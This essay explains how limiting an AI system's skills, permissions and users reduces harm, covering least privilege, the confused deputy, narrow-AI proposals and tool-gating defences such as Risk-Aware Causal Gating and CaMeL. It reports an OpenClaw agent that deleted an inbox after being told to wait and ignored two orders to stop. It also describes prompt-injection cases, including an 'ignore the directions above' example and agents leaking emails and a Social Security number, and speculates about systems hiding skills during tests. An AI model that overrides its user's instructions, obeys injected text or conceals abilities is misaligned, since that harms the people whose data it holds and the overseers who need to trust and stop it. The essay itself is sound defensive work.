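# Restricting the scope of AI systems to limit what an adversary can do with them

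## Scope, adversaries and the actions a system makes available

The scope of an AI system is what it can know, do and access, and what people can use it for. Restricting scope is one way to reduce the harm that an adversary can do with the system. The adversary may be a person or another AI that would use the system to cause harm, or the system itself when it acts against its operators. Computer security has had a version of this idea since the 1970s, in which a program or user gets only the access that the job requires. The idea is relevant again for AI because the leading systems are general-purpose.

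General models are trained on broad data and can attempt tasks in many fields. The best known are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A company that licenses one to answer its mail also gets a system that can write code, translate Finnish and explain chemistry, even if the company doesn't need those abilities.

A language model by itself only outputs text. It becomes an agent, a system that takes actions in several steps, when the software around it carries out some of what that text requests. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the usual cycle. The host software shows the model a list of tools, such as a mail search or a file editor. The model outputs a structured request to use one of them, known as a tool call. The host executes the call and adds the result to the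 text the model uses to produce its next step. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a file. That request can lead to calls that search the mail, retrieve messages and write to local storage. Because the host executes the calls, it can also refuse them.

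### Skills, permissions and users

Someone can restrict a system's scope in three places. The first is the model's skills, meaning what it can do under any prompt. A developer can train a model for one field only, leave hazardous material out of its training data, or retrain it later to remove a capability. An email assistant whose model lacks knowledge of malicious software will not write any, but it may still send an adversary the payroll file, because forwarding a file takes no special skill.

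A permission is an action, tool or piece of data that a system may use, regardless of its skills. If a company withdraws its assistant's access to the payroll folder, no prompt will get the assistant to retrieve files from it. Withdrawing access doesn't change what the model knows, though. Someone who wants an explanation of malicious software needs only text, which a model with no tools can supply.

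Limits on users determine who can reach the system or a particular capability within it. An identity check can keep a stranger from reaching either the payroll file or the malicious software. It doesn't change what admitted users can do, and one of them may be an adversary or may have lost a password to one. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, saw the biggest complication in securing a shared computer as the possibility that the intruder is "an otherwise legitimate user".

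### One email assistant, three adversaries

A company's staff might share an email assistant that runs on a general model and can search mailboxes, open shared files, and draft and send replies.

An employee could misuse an AI system, for instance by asking it for a colleague's salary letters. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, chat access, file storage and a command line. Some of the researchers played "non-owners", people who could message an agent but had no authority over it. One non-owner said the request was urgent and got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the person asking, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number that the team had planted in an email, but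 disclosed the number when asked for the whole email. The agents had no restrictions on their tools, and the study aimed to show that such failures occur, not to estimate how often.

An outside AI agent doesn't need an account at the company to send its assistant a message containing hostile instructions. It only needs the assistant's address. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) assumes a similar adversary, who controls the outside agents or tools that a user's own agent deals with. In its example, an AI travel agent queries a flight search service, and the reply contains an instruction to pay $500 to the attacker. Criminals have started to try this method by email. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions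 for AI assistants alongside the bait for human readers.

The third adversary is the assistant itself. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. It began deleting emails anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue twice ordered it to stop, then ran to the computer to kill the process. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. The large inbox likely filled that space, and the order to wait was lost when the software compressed the earlier text. Nothing here suggests a hidden aim, but a system that had one could have used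 the same permissions, probably in a way that was harder to notice.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

OpenClaw's task was to suggest deletions, so it did not need permission to delete. Under the security principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its current task needs. This is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse, and they compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know". To show why users need different levels of authority, they gave the example of an airline where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent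 can supply, but only a boarding agent can print the full passenger list.

The privileges an airline clerk needs are fairly stable, but those an AI agent needs change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent instructed to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and no developer has specified them in advance.

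The wrong person can exploit even a well-chosen permission. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form a computer can run, kept statistics on its own use in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

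Each part had worked as its designers intended. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the user who ran it and the engineers who licensed it, with no means of marking which authority lay behind which request. A confused deputy is a component tricked in this way into using its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Least privilege goes only part of the way towards a cure. Had the engineers limited the licence to the statistics file, the billing file would have been safe, but a user could still have named the statistics file, and the compiler could not do its job without access to that. Hardy's own remedy was to tie the permission to the request. The user passes the compiler a token that both identifies the output file and authorizes writing to it, and a user who holds no token for the billing file has none to pass. (Security engineers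 call such a token a capability, a word that AI researchers use for a skill.)

### Prompt injection

Language models have a harder version of the confused deputy problem. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an AI reads, and the AI follows them as if its user had given them. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside posted examples. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to translate a text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions above and output a taunt. The model output the taunt, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain a trick.

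Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing language models. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts the next piece from all of it, with no built-in boundary between what to obey and what only to read. Developers can mark the boundary or train the model to respect it, which lowers the odds of an attack succeeding. David C doubts that they will ever bring the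 odds to zero and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Developers also can't simply train a model to ignore all outside instructions, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an agent needs to follow a new tool's documentation to learn how to use it.

The consequence is severe for the email assistant, because strangers can write to the inbox it has to work on. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the assistant can call. The article relays a rule for limiting this risk, which is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. While reading a stranger's email, the assistant could then use only the tools that the company would let the stranger use.

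### Added actions

It is tempting to judge a restriction by how much the system can no longer do. But the adversary may be able to do those things anyway. Let B stand for the resources an adversary already has, and R(B) for the set of harms they can do with those resources. Let R(B with S) be the set of harms they can do when they can also use system S. The added actions of S are then

R(B with S) − R(B),

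that is, the harms they can do with the system and could not do without it. Narrowing S helps only if this difference shrinks, and B includes every other system the adversary can reach.

Suppose a fraudster has a laptop, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) and a stolen login to a company's email assistant. Suppose also that there are only six harmful actions to consider.

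| Action | Fraudster's own resources | Full assistant | Assistant with fewer skills | Assistant that cannot send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a persuasive scam message | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Translate it into ten languages | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Draft a false invoice | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Write code for a fake login page | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Read the finance director's mail | no | yes | yes | yes |
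| Send mail from the director's address | no | yes | yes | no |

The full assistant can do all six, but it adds only the last two to what the fraudster can already do. Suppose the company replaces the general model with a narrower one that cannot do the first four. The assistant loses two thirds of its harmful actions, but the fraudster can still do all six by writing the invoice with the open-weight model and sending it through the assistant. If the company instead keeps the general model and withdraws the permission to send, it removes only one action, but this halves the number of added actions. Which restriction works better depends on the fraudster. For one with no model of their own and no talent for writing or code, all six actions would be added ones, and the narrower model would remove four of them.

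Researchers who measure misuse use the same subtraction with different baselines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses pre-existing technologies as the baseline for the "marginal risk" of open models, and found that the research of the time was insufficient to characterize that risk. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) subtracts the share of malicious tasks that a weak model completes when asked directly from the share that a strong model completes under attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from attackers who use little or no AI. That baseline is narrower than B, so it attributes harms to a system even if the attacker could have caused them with another AI. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds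 minimal risk if it only replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison.

A set of possible actions is a crude measure because it leaves out the resources each action requires. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the "work factor", which compares the resources needed to get round a barrier with those the attacker has. Trying all 456,976 four-letter passwords would take a person at a keyboard a long time, but a computer that tries a million per second would finish in less than a second. AI can change the resources an attack requires without making any new kind of harm possible. For this reason, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* separately estimates how much AI raises an attack's chance of success, the number of attacks and the value of the targets within reach. The definition above can account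 for these changes if sending ten thousand tailored scam letters a day counts as a different action from sending ten.

B also differs between the email assistant's three adversaries. An employee already has a mailbox, a desk in the building and colleagues who will answer questions. The outside agent may run on an excellent model but have no access to the company, so it would mostly gain permissions. The assistant acting on its own account has hardly any resources except those its operators gave it, so nearly every harm it can do is an added action. B changes over time too. When a developer releases an open-weight model with a new skill, everyone who can run the model gains that skill, and withholding it from other systems achieves less.

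### Four views

People who want to limit what adversaries can do with AI disagree about which restrictions work best. Some would have developers build each system for one job, so that it lacks most of the skills an adversary might want. Others would keep general models but limit their permissions to what the current task requires. A third group would reserve hazardous capabilities for users who have shown who they are and why they need them. Sceptics expect little from limits on single systems, because an adversary can turn to a different system or combine several.

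## The case for building each system for one job

Advocates of narrow systems want each system's skills, and not just its instructions, to be limited to a single field or task. The standard example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. No prompt will get AlphaFold to write a scam email, because it can't produce text. A company could instead tell a general model to discuss only proteins, but the model would still be able to write the email, and someone might find a prompt that gets it to. Most people who favour narrow systems worry mainly about AI escaping human control and developed their arguments with that danger in mind, so how well the arguments work against a fraudster is a separate question.

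### Comprehensive AI Services

Many early writers on AI risk pictured advanced AI as a single agent with something like a mind, pursuing its goal by whatever means worked. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a different model, called Comprehensive AI Services, in which people develop AI systems as products that provide services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources. A translation service, for example, takes a text, returns it in another language and stops. Its developers can penalize it in training for using extra computing time, so it has no incentive to acquire more computers or make long-term plans.

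General ability belongs to the whole collection of services, which can grow to cover almost any task because one of its services is developing new ones. If a hospital needs a system to read a new type of scan, the development services build one, and no single system has to read scans, translate contracts and run a laboratory. Drexler expected AI research to speed up in the same way, with specialized tools helping people build better tools, and saw no need for a system that rewrites itself. Agents still exist in this model, but only as one "class of service-providing products". Drexler warned that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and did not claim that the arrangement was safe in itself.

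Drexler argued that a service can have a bounded task without having bounded knowledge. His example was translation, since a translator does better work if it knows a lot about the world. A service built to translate menus might also know a good deal of chemistry. That makes little difference while it only translates, but someone who stole the underlying model and retrained it could make use of that knowledge.

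Language models greatly widened the gap between what a system is assigned to do and what it knows. In 2019 Drexler imagined specialized systems providing specialized services. By 2023 single models were translating, summarizing, answering medical questions and writing code. Drexler still thought the services model fitted reality quite well, because developers were adapting general models to particular roles through prompts and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data). But Drexler conceded that language models had weakened the argument that a unified general system would be more complex to build than a set of services, and that they could play a power-seeking character as readily as any other. By then Drexler expected the main threat to come from people who were irresponsible, malicious or seeking power. Giving a general model a focused role limits what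 such people can do with it only as long as they can't get it out of that role.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), a physicist, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the greatest danger comes from AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system can carry out long tasks or take consequential actions without much human oversight. A general system can do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. An intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. In Aguirre's view, a system with all three properties could replace people outright and would be very hard to control, so governments should prevent companies from building one.

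The proposed law would make developers of such systems strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if nobody could show they were at fault. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive. A narrow system has "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" that its developer designed and trained it for. A passive system can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.

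Aguirre also proposes tiers of regulation that depend on how many of the three properties are strong. With one strong property, a system needs no approval before training, though regulators may require a safety case (a structured argument that its risks are acceptably low) before anyone deploys it. With two, the developer has to register the system before training and submit to independent audits before deployment. With all three, a government has to approve the safety plan before training starts. A further tier prohibits models that exceed a cap on computing power. Leaving that cap aside, the count gives these results:

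| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | weak | strong | weak | 1 |
| AlphaFold | weak | weak | strong | 1 |
| Expert virology model that only answers questions | weak | weak | strong | 1 |
| Self-driving car better than any human driver | strong | weak | strong | 2 |
| System with all three properties | strong | strong | strong | 3 |

The virology model is in the same tier as AlphaFold, although it would be far more useful to a terrorist. Aguirre wrote in a footnote that such a model "should probably go in a higher tier". The exception is necessary because the count measures how hard a system would be to control, which is a poor guide to what a person could do with it.

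### Tool AI

Aguirre calls the permitted alternative Tool AI. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, gives three examples of the least worrying kind, each with only one of the properties. They are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A tool may also combine two of the properties, as a highly intelligent general system would if it answered questions but took no actions. Aguirre expects tools of this sort to need much more effort to manage. He compares them to a chainsaw, which can still take off a leg, rather than to a pet tiger.

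Like Drexler, Aguirre would combine AI tools and ordinary software into larger systems that people can monitor. Only the whole system would be both general and highly capable, and people would make the important decisions. Any part that acts on its own would need a guarantee, by which Aguirre means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour will eventually supply them for AI, but so far such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

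The chapter treats misuse separately. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find chemists, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable and obedient tool could replace the whole team. To prevent such misuse, Aguirre relies largely on limiting users rather than making the tool narrower. The chapter proposes improving existing safeguards, managing access responsibly and restricting what developers release to the public, since people can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

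### From properties to research programmes

In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. A committee including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark wrote the first draft of the resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which reproduces Aguirre's diagram of the three properties and derives a line of research from each. Researchers could train "minimally-agentic" systems, which have little autonomy. They could make "domain-scoped" systems by removing risky knowledge from a general model or by training a second model to imitate it in a single field (distillation). Or they could build "capability-scoped" systems, whose abilities are limited even within their field.

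Its examples concern loss of control. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor clever, and AlphaFold is clever but neither general nor autonomous, so both are easy to control. A self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would have two of the properties, but the *Singapore Consensus* rates its loss-of-control risk as negligible because it can only drive. (Under Aguirre's tiers the same car would need registration and independent audits, which makes sense for a machine that can kill pedestrians without ever escaping anyone's control.)

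The 2026 edition keeps the three lines of research and pairs each with a more familiar technique. For autonomy, it proposes sandboxing, which limits what an agent can directly affect. For generality, it proposes unlearning, which removes a capability from a trained model. For intelligence, it recommends choosing a model no more capable than the job requires, since people often ask AI for simple things like facts and summaries. It reports that these methods are not always reliable or commercially competitive.

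Only some of these methods produce narrow systems. An agent in a sandbox may be a fully general model with fewer permissions. Unlearning might remove virology from a model that can still write code and draft a convincing fake invoice. Distilling a model's skills in a single field into a new model comes closer to Drexler's original idea, provided the other skills don't transfer too.

### Narrow agents

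A system can be narrow and still act on its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to make agents less dangerous. Developers can confine an agent's knowledge to one domain, reduce the range of actions open to it, or limit how far ahead it can plan. They can build a narrow agent by training a model on limited data for a specific task or by distilling it from a general model. Self-driving cars are an existing example of narrow agents.

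Bengio and colleagues reason much as Aguirre does but divide agency differently. They say a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances" (the actions available to it), and argue that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They treat narrowness as a limit on intelligence, but caution that it can't entirely remove the risks of agency. Their own main proposal is a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities and has no goals, but has broad rather than narrow knowledge. They acknowledge that someone could use it to design a bioweapon, or could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. The second possibility is also a problem for Aguirre's category of passive systems, because it requires only a modest modification.

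In 2022, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered specialization as a way to limit AI systems that plan and understand their own situation. Carlsmith's example is a system that excels at one kind of scientific research but has no skill at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. It would be about as useful for curing cancer as a system with all those skills, and much less dangerous. It would have more trouble gaining or keeping power, so it would have more reason to cooperate with people. Specialized systems can also be better at their jobs, just as a good torch is brighter than the one on a phone.

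Carlsmith had serious reservations, though. People carry phones because one device is more convenient than a separate torch, camera and microphone, and manufacturers that change their product would rather not buy new robots. Some jobs, such as running a company, offer too little data to train a specialist from scratch, so developers may have to start from a general model. A system with a single speciality can also be enough to cause a disaster. Carlsmith mentions systems that could copy themselves onto other computers, design a virus, control automated weapons or swing an election.

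### Three arguments for narrowness

Proponents give three reasons why a narrow system might be safer, and they often don't distinguish them. One is that it lacks hazardous skills. Carlsmith's AI cancer researcher, for example, is less dangerous because it can't hack. Whether this argument holds depends entirely on the field. A virology model has a hazardous skill by design, and even a model for pharmacists needs information about lethal doses.

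Another reason is that a narrow system cannot act outside its field. AlphaGo only outputs moves on a board, so the worst it can do is lose. Even a system with hazardous knowledge can be limited this way, like the menu translator that knows chemistry, as long as it only translates. But a narrow system can still do serious harm within its field. A self-driving car, for example, can run someone over, even though it can't empty a bank account.

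Finally, a narrow system may be easier to check. Developers of a mail-sorting program can run it on a million old messages and count the mistakes, but nobody can list everything people will ask a general model to do. Carlsmith expected the behaviour of less capable systems to be easier to anticipate and correct, and Aguirre's demand for a failure probability is more realistic for a small range of tasks. Checking does not prevent harm by itself, but it gives operators reason to believe that the system lacks harmful skills and stays within its field.

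### The three adversaries again

When the adversary is a person, the most important argument for a narrow system is that it lacks skills the person could use, but this applies only to skills the person can't get elsewhere. A novice who wants to make a poison gains less from a system that knows no chemistry, but the fraudster can write messages with an open-weight model instead of the email assistant. Confining the assistant to email doesn't help much either, because its job includes reading the finance director's mail and sending messages in the director's name.

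An outside AI agent mostly seeks the company's access, so it helps that a narrow system can't act outside its field. Suppose the company replaces its assistant with a program that can only assign each message to one of five folders. An attacker can hide instructions in an email to forward the payroll file, but the program can't follow them because it only outputs a folder number. At worst, it puts an urgent message in with the spam. A program that only drafts and sends replies gives much less protection, because an attacker who can influence its replies may be able to get the payroll figures into one. Keep The Future Human notes that narrow systems may still fail on unusual cases, sometimes in ways an adversary can exploit.

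Missing skills matter most when the adversary is the system itself, because a system that never learned to hack or persuade has little else to draw on. This is also when it matters most to check that the skills are really missing. A company can test whether a fraudster could get a scam letter out of its assistant by trying to get one. It is harder to test for a skill that the system has reason to conceal, because a system with a hidden aim would also behave well during the test. A narrower range of tasks should leave fewer places for such a skill to go unnoticed.

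### Can narrow systems compete?

Shortly after Drexler's report appeared, Richard Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services would each be hard to make safe, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that was superhuman at nearly everything, but he disagreed about what would come next.

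Much of the case rests on tasks that don't divide neatly. To write the critique, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and kept changing during the writing. It isn't obvious how an "understanding" service would pass that impression to an "essay-writing" service. Developers could let the division of work emerge from training, which often performs better than a division that people design. But then nobody would know what each part does, and Drexler's model requires every service to have a known task. Ngo pointed out that without this requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

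Ngo also expected many services to need the same underlying abilities, so that merging them would be cheaper than training each one separately. This has largely proved true of language models. Drexler later replied that a general model can still fill a focused role, and that generality even makes specialization easier. Using general models this way preserves the services but loses much of the protection that comes from missing skills, because the same model that summarizes invoices in one role can write malicious code in another.

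A system that coordinates the other services by assigning them work would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to follow long plans, so it would closely resemble the agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this coordinator into bounded services too, but then the question is again whether the divided version can compete. Drexler also argues in his report that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Ngo expected the opposite, because a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice.

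Aguirre's proposals suggest another reply. If governments impose strict liability that makes a unified agent too expensive to deploy, a narrow system doesn't have to outperform it. This would work only where the law applies, and Ngo doubted that countries would coordinate well enough to stop everyone from building unified agents.

The dilemma is also less severe for some jobs than for others. Predicting the shape of a protein is a well-defined problem with a great deal of data, and AlphaFold does it very well without being able to do anything else. Answering a company's email can require a much wider range of abilities, since a good reply might depend on knowing some tax law, writing in Finnish or recognizing that a customer is annoyed. The obvious choice for that job is a general model in a focused role, and most of the protection then has to come from limits on what the model may do or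 who may use it.

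## The case for narrowing permissions instead of the model

Security engineers mostly accept that a general model will have more skills than its job requires, and they work on the software around it. They assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and they try to limit what it can do when that happens. For example, an assistant might still follow a hidden instruction to forward a payroll file, but the attempt will fail if the host software provides no way to forward files during that task.

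The main alternative to narrowing permissions is to get better at spotting attacks, either by training the model or by putting a filter in front of it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such defences can look much stronger than they are. It tested ten defences against prompt injection, first with a fixed, hand-written attack and then with attacks that another AI model kept revising based on which ones succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that detects injected instructions, stopped the fixed attack every time on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but the revised attacks got past it in 28% of cases. Three defences that limit the agent's actions kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of task.

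### Why agents strain least privilege

To apply least privilege, someone must know what a task requires. Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much they leave open. A request to change the user's address to a stated one specifies both the action and its details. A request to pay the bill in a file specifies the action, but the amount and the payee are in the file. A request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address specifies no action, so the permissions it requires depend on a page that an adversary may have written.

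That last kind of request was the most dangerous. With no defence in place, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of such cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds. An operator who grants whatever permissions the list requires lets the list's author choose them. Two of the defences in the study, Progent and DRIFT, work out an agent's permissions from the user's request, and for many of these tasks they limit the agent to read-only tools. This blocks the attacker but can also prevent the agent from completing the list.

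Agents also put more parties between a request and its result. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five: the user, the organization that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it assigns work to, and the tools. In a well-designed system, authority can only shrink as it passes from one to the next. The service at the end of the chain receives a valid credential, but that doesn't show whether the user wanted this particular action. Surapani and colleagues therefore propose that software check every tool call as it happens, based on who delegated the authority and where the content that prompted the call came from.

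Compulsory approvals and coarse lists of permitted tools both make agents less useful, as *APPA* (2026) notes. Asking the user to approve each action would be simpler, but frequent requests cause "approval fatigue". A user who has already approved forty requests is unlikely to read the next one closely.

### Where an operator can cut permissions

An operator can limit an agent's permissions at several levels, each of which rules out something different for the email assistant.

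| What the operator limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Which tools the model sees | A request for a summary brings up no tool for sending or deleting |
| When it sees them | The send tool appears only after a check on the recipient |
| The arguments of a call | The assistant may send mail only to addresses inside the company |
| The data in a call | It may send a customer the price list but nothing from the payroll file |
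| What a sub-agent inherits | A calendar sub-agent can see meeting times but not the mailbox |

Rules about which tools a model may use are the easiest to enforce, since the host only has to compare the name of a tool with a list. A rule about payroll data is much harder to enforce because the software has to track where each figure came from, even after a model has rewritten it as part of a sentence.

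Hiding a tool also differs from refusing a call to it. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) point out in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* that most guardrails check an action after the model has tried to take it. They prefer to hide the tool from the model until the task requires it.

### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

Risk-Aware Causal Gating controls which tools are visible to the model at each step of a task. It relies on a contract that people write in advance for each tool. The contract lists the facts that must be in place before the tool can run, the facts it produces, its cost and its risk level. For a risky tool, it also lists authorization variables, which are facts such as "recipient confirmed" that must hold before the tool becomes visible.

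Reading and searching are low risk. Reversible changes to the user's own data, such as creating a draft or moving a file, are medium risk. Actions that can't be undone, are visible to outsiders or transfer something of value are high risk; these include sending, deleting, sharing and paying. Two people labelled the tools independently, and where they disagreed (for example, on whether creating a draft was low or medium risk), the tool got the higher label.

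The levels have weights of 0, 1 and 4, and the sum of the weights of all visible tools is the *weighted attack surface*. An assistant that can see tools for drafting, sending and deleting has a surface of

1 + 4 + 4 = 9,

while one that can only search and read has a surface of 0. Iyer and Suresh Babu set the high weight well above the medium one so that a single irreversible action counts for more than a short chain of reversible ones. The total is useful for comparing menus but isn't a measure of expected harm. In particular, a surface of 0 doesn't make an assistant harmless, because reading counts as low risk even when the file contains everyone's salary.

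At each step, the software first looks for a chain of tools that leads from the facts already in place to the user's goal. It prefers the chain with the lowest score, where

score = number of steps + λ × (sum of the risk weights).

The operator sets λ according to how much inconvenience they will accept for safety. Suppose a single deletion would reach the goal, and so would a search followed by a read. At the default setting, λ = 2, the deletion scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and the search and read score 2, so the software picks the search and read, which is the safer chain. At λ = 0 it would pick the deletion, because that takes one step instead of two.

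The software then checks the next tools on the chain and hides any medium-risk or high-risk ones that still lack authorization. If no tools remain, it shows the least risky tool that could supply the missing authorization, such as one that prompts the user to confirm a payment. If no such tool exists, it blocks the action and requests help.

One test task is to write and send a reply to an email from Dana about a budget. If the software shows only the next tool in the chain, the weighted attack surface changes as follows.

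| Step | Visible tool | Surface with gating | Surface if draft, send and delete are always visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search mail | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | Read Dana's email | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | Create a draft | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | Send the draft | 4 | 9 |

If Dana's email contains a hidden instruction to delete the thread, the model has no tool for deleting it. If the user only wants a summary, the model doesn't have the send tool either.

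The method depends on where the authorization comes from. Reading Dana's email sets "recipient confirmed", but the software takes that fact from verified metadata, not from the body of the message. Otherwise a stranger could authorize the action by writing that the recipient was confirmed. The method therefore forbids any tool that copies or summarizes outside content from setting an authorization variable.

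### How well the gate worked

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks with a library of 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful before the agent had authorization for it. The first agent they tested was scripted to obey every injected instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool. With all the tools visible, the average surface was 95 and every attack succeeded. A filter that showed only the tools needed next, regardless of risk, let through 25% of attacks. Risk-Aware Causal Gating let through none and still completed every task at the default setting. When λ was only 0.5, the software kept choosing dangerous shortcuts that the gate then blocked, and half of the tasks that needed authorization failed.

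The same comparison gave identical results for seven real models: three versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and three of Amazon's Nova models. Each model faced 240 attacks per method. The rate of dangerous calls fell from 25% under the filter that ignored risk to zero under gating. Every model completed all the tasks that needed authorization, and the gate increased the text they processed by about 17%.

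This agreement is weak evidence about the models, because the 25% comes from the design of the test. 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut, and every model took it whenever it was available. Where the hosting service allowed it, the test also forced the model to choose a tool, so a model offered only a dangerous one may have had no way to decline. The zero is also unsurprising, because a model can't call a tool that the host withholds. The tests do show that an operator can withhold tools this strictly without making the tasks impossible, at least on tasks that the inventors wrote themselves, but they have not yet tried the method on an independent set of attacks.

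The defence fails if an attacker can forge authorization. In another 240 trials, Iyer and Suresh Babu let the injected text set the authorization variable directly, and the attack success rate went back up to 25%, as if there were no gate. An operator therefore has to list correctly which tools may set which variables. The list is fairly short, and a reviewer can inspect it without running the model.

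### CaMeL

Developers can't hide the send tool from an agent whose task requires sending something. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that lets an agent act on untrusted content without letting that content choose the actions. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that it seemed "like an important advance".

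The design builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find some meeting notes and send a summary to Julie. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, a planning model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, gets a summary and sends it to Julie. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes the summary along without showing it to the planning model.

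If the notes contain an instruction to copy in a stranger, it may well mislead the quarantined model into writing a strange summary. But the program has no step that sends anything to the stranger, and the notes can't add one. A related design, *SPA* (2026), also gives the quarantined model no memory of the plan and requires it to answer in a fixed format.

Fixing the sequence of actions doesn't fully protect the data. If the program takes Julie's address from the notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can change the address. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this information against the operator's rules before each tool call. For example, a rule might forbid sending anything derived from the payroll file to someone who can't access that file.

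The labels would be hard to use without the two models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that when a single model reads everything, the restrictions on its output build up quickly. After the model reads one email from a stranger, the software has to treat whatever the model writes next as possibly the stranger's work. Keeping strangers' text away from the planner avoids this problem. *APPA* instead gives the agent approved ways to recover from a blocked action, so it doesn't have to abandon the task.

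### Security and completed tasks

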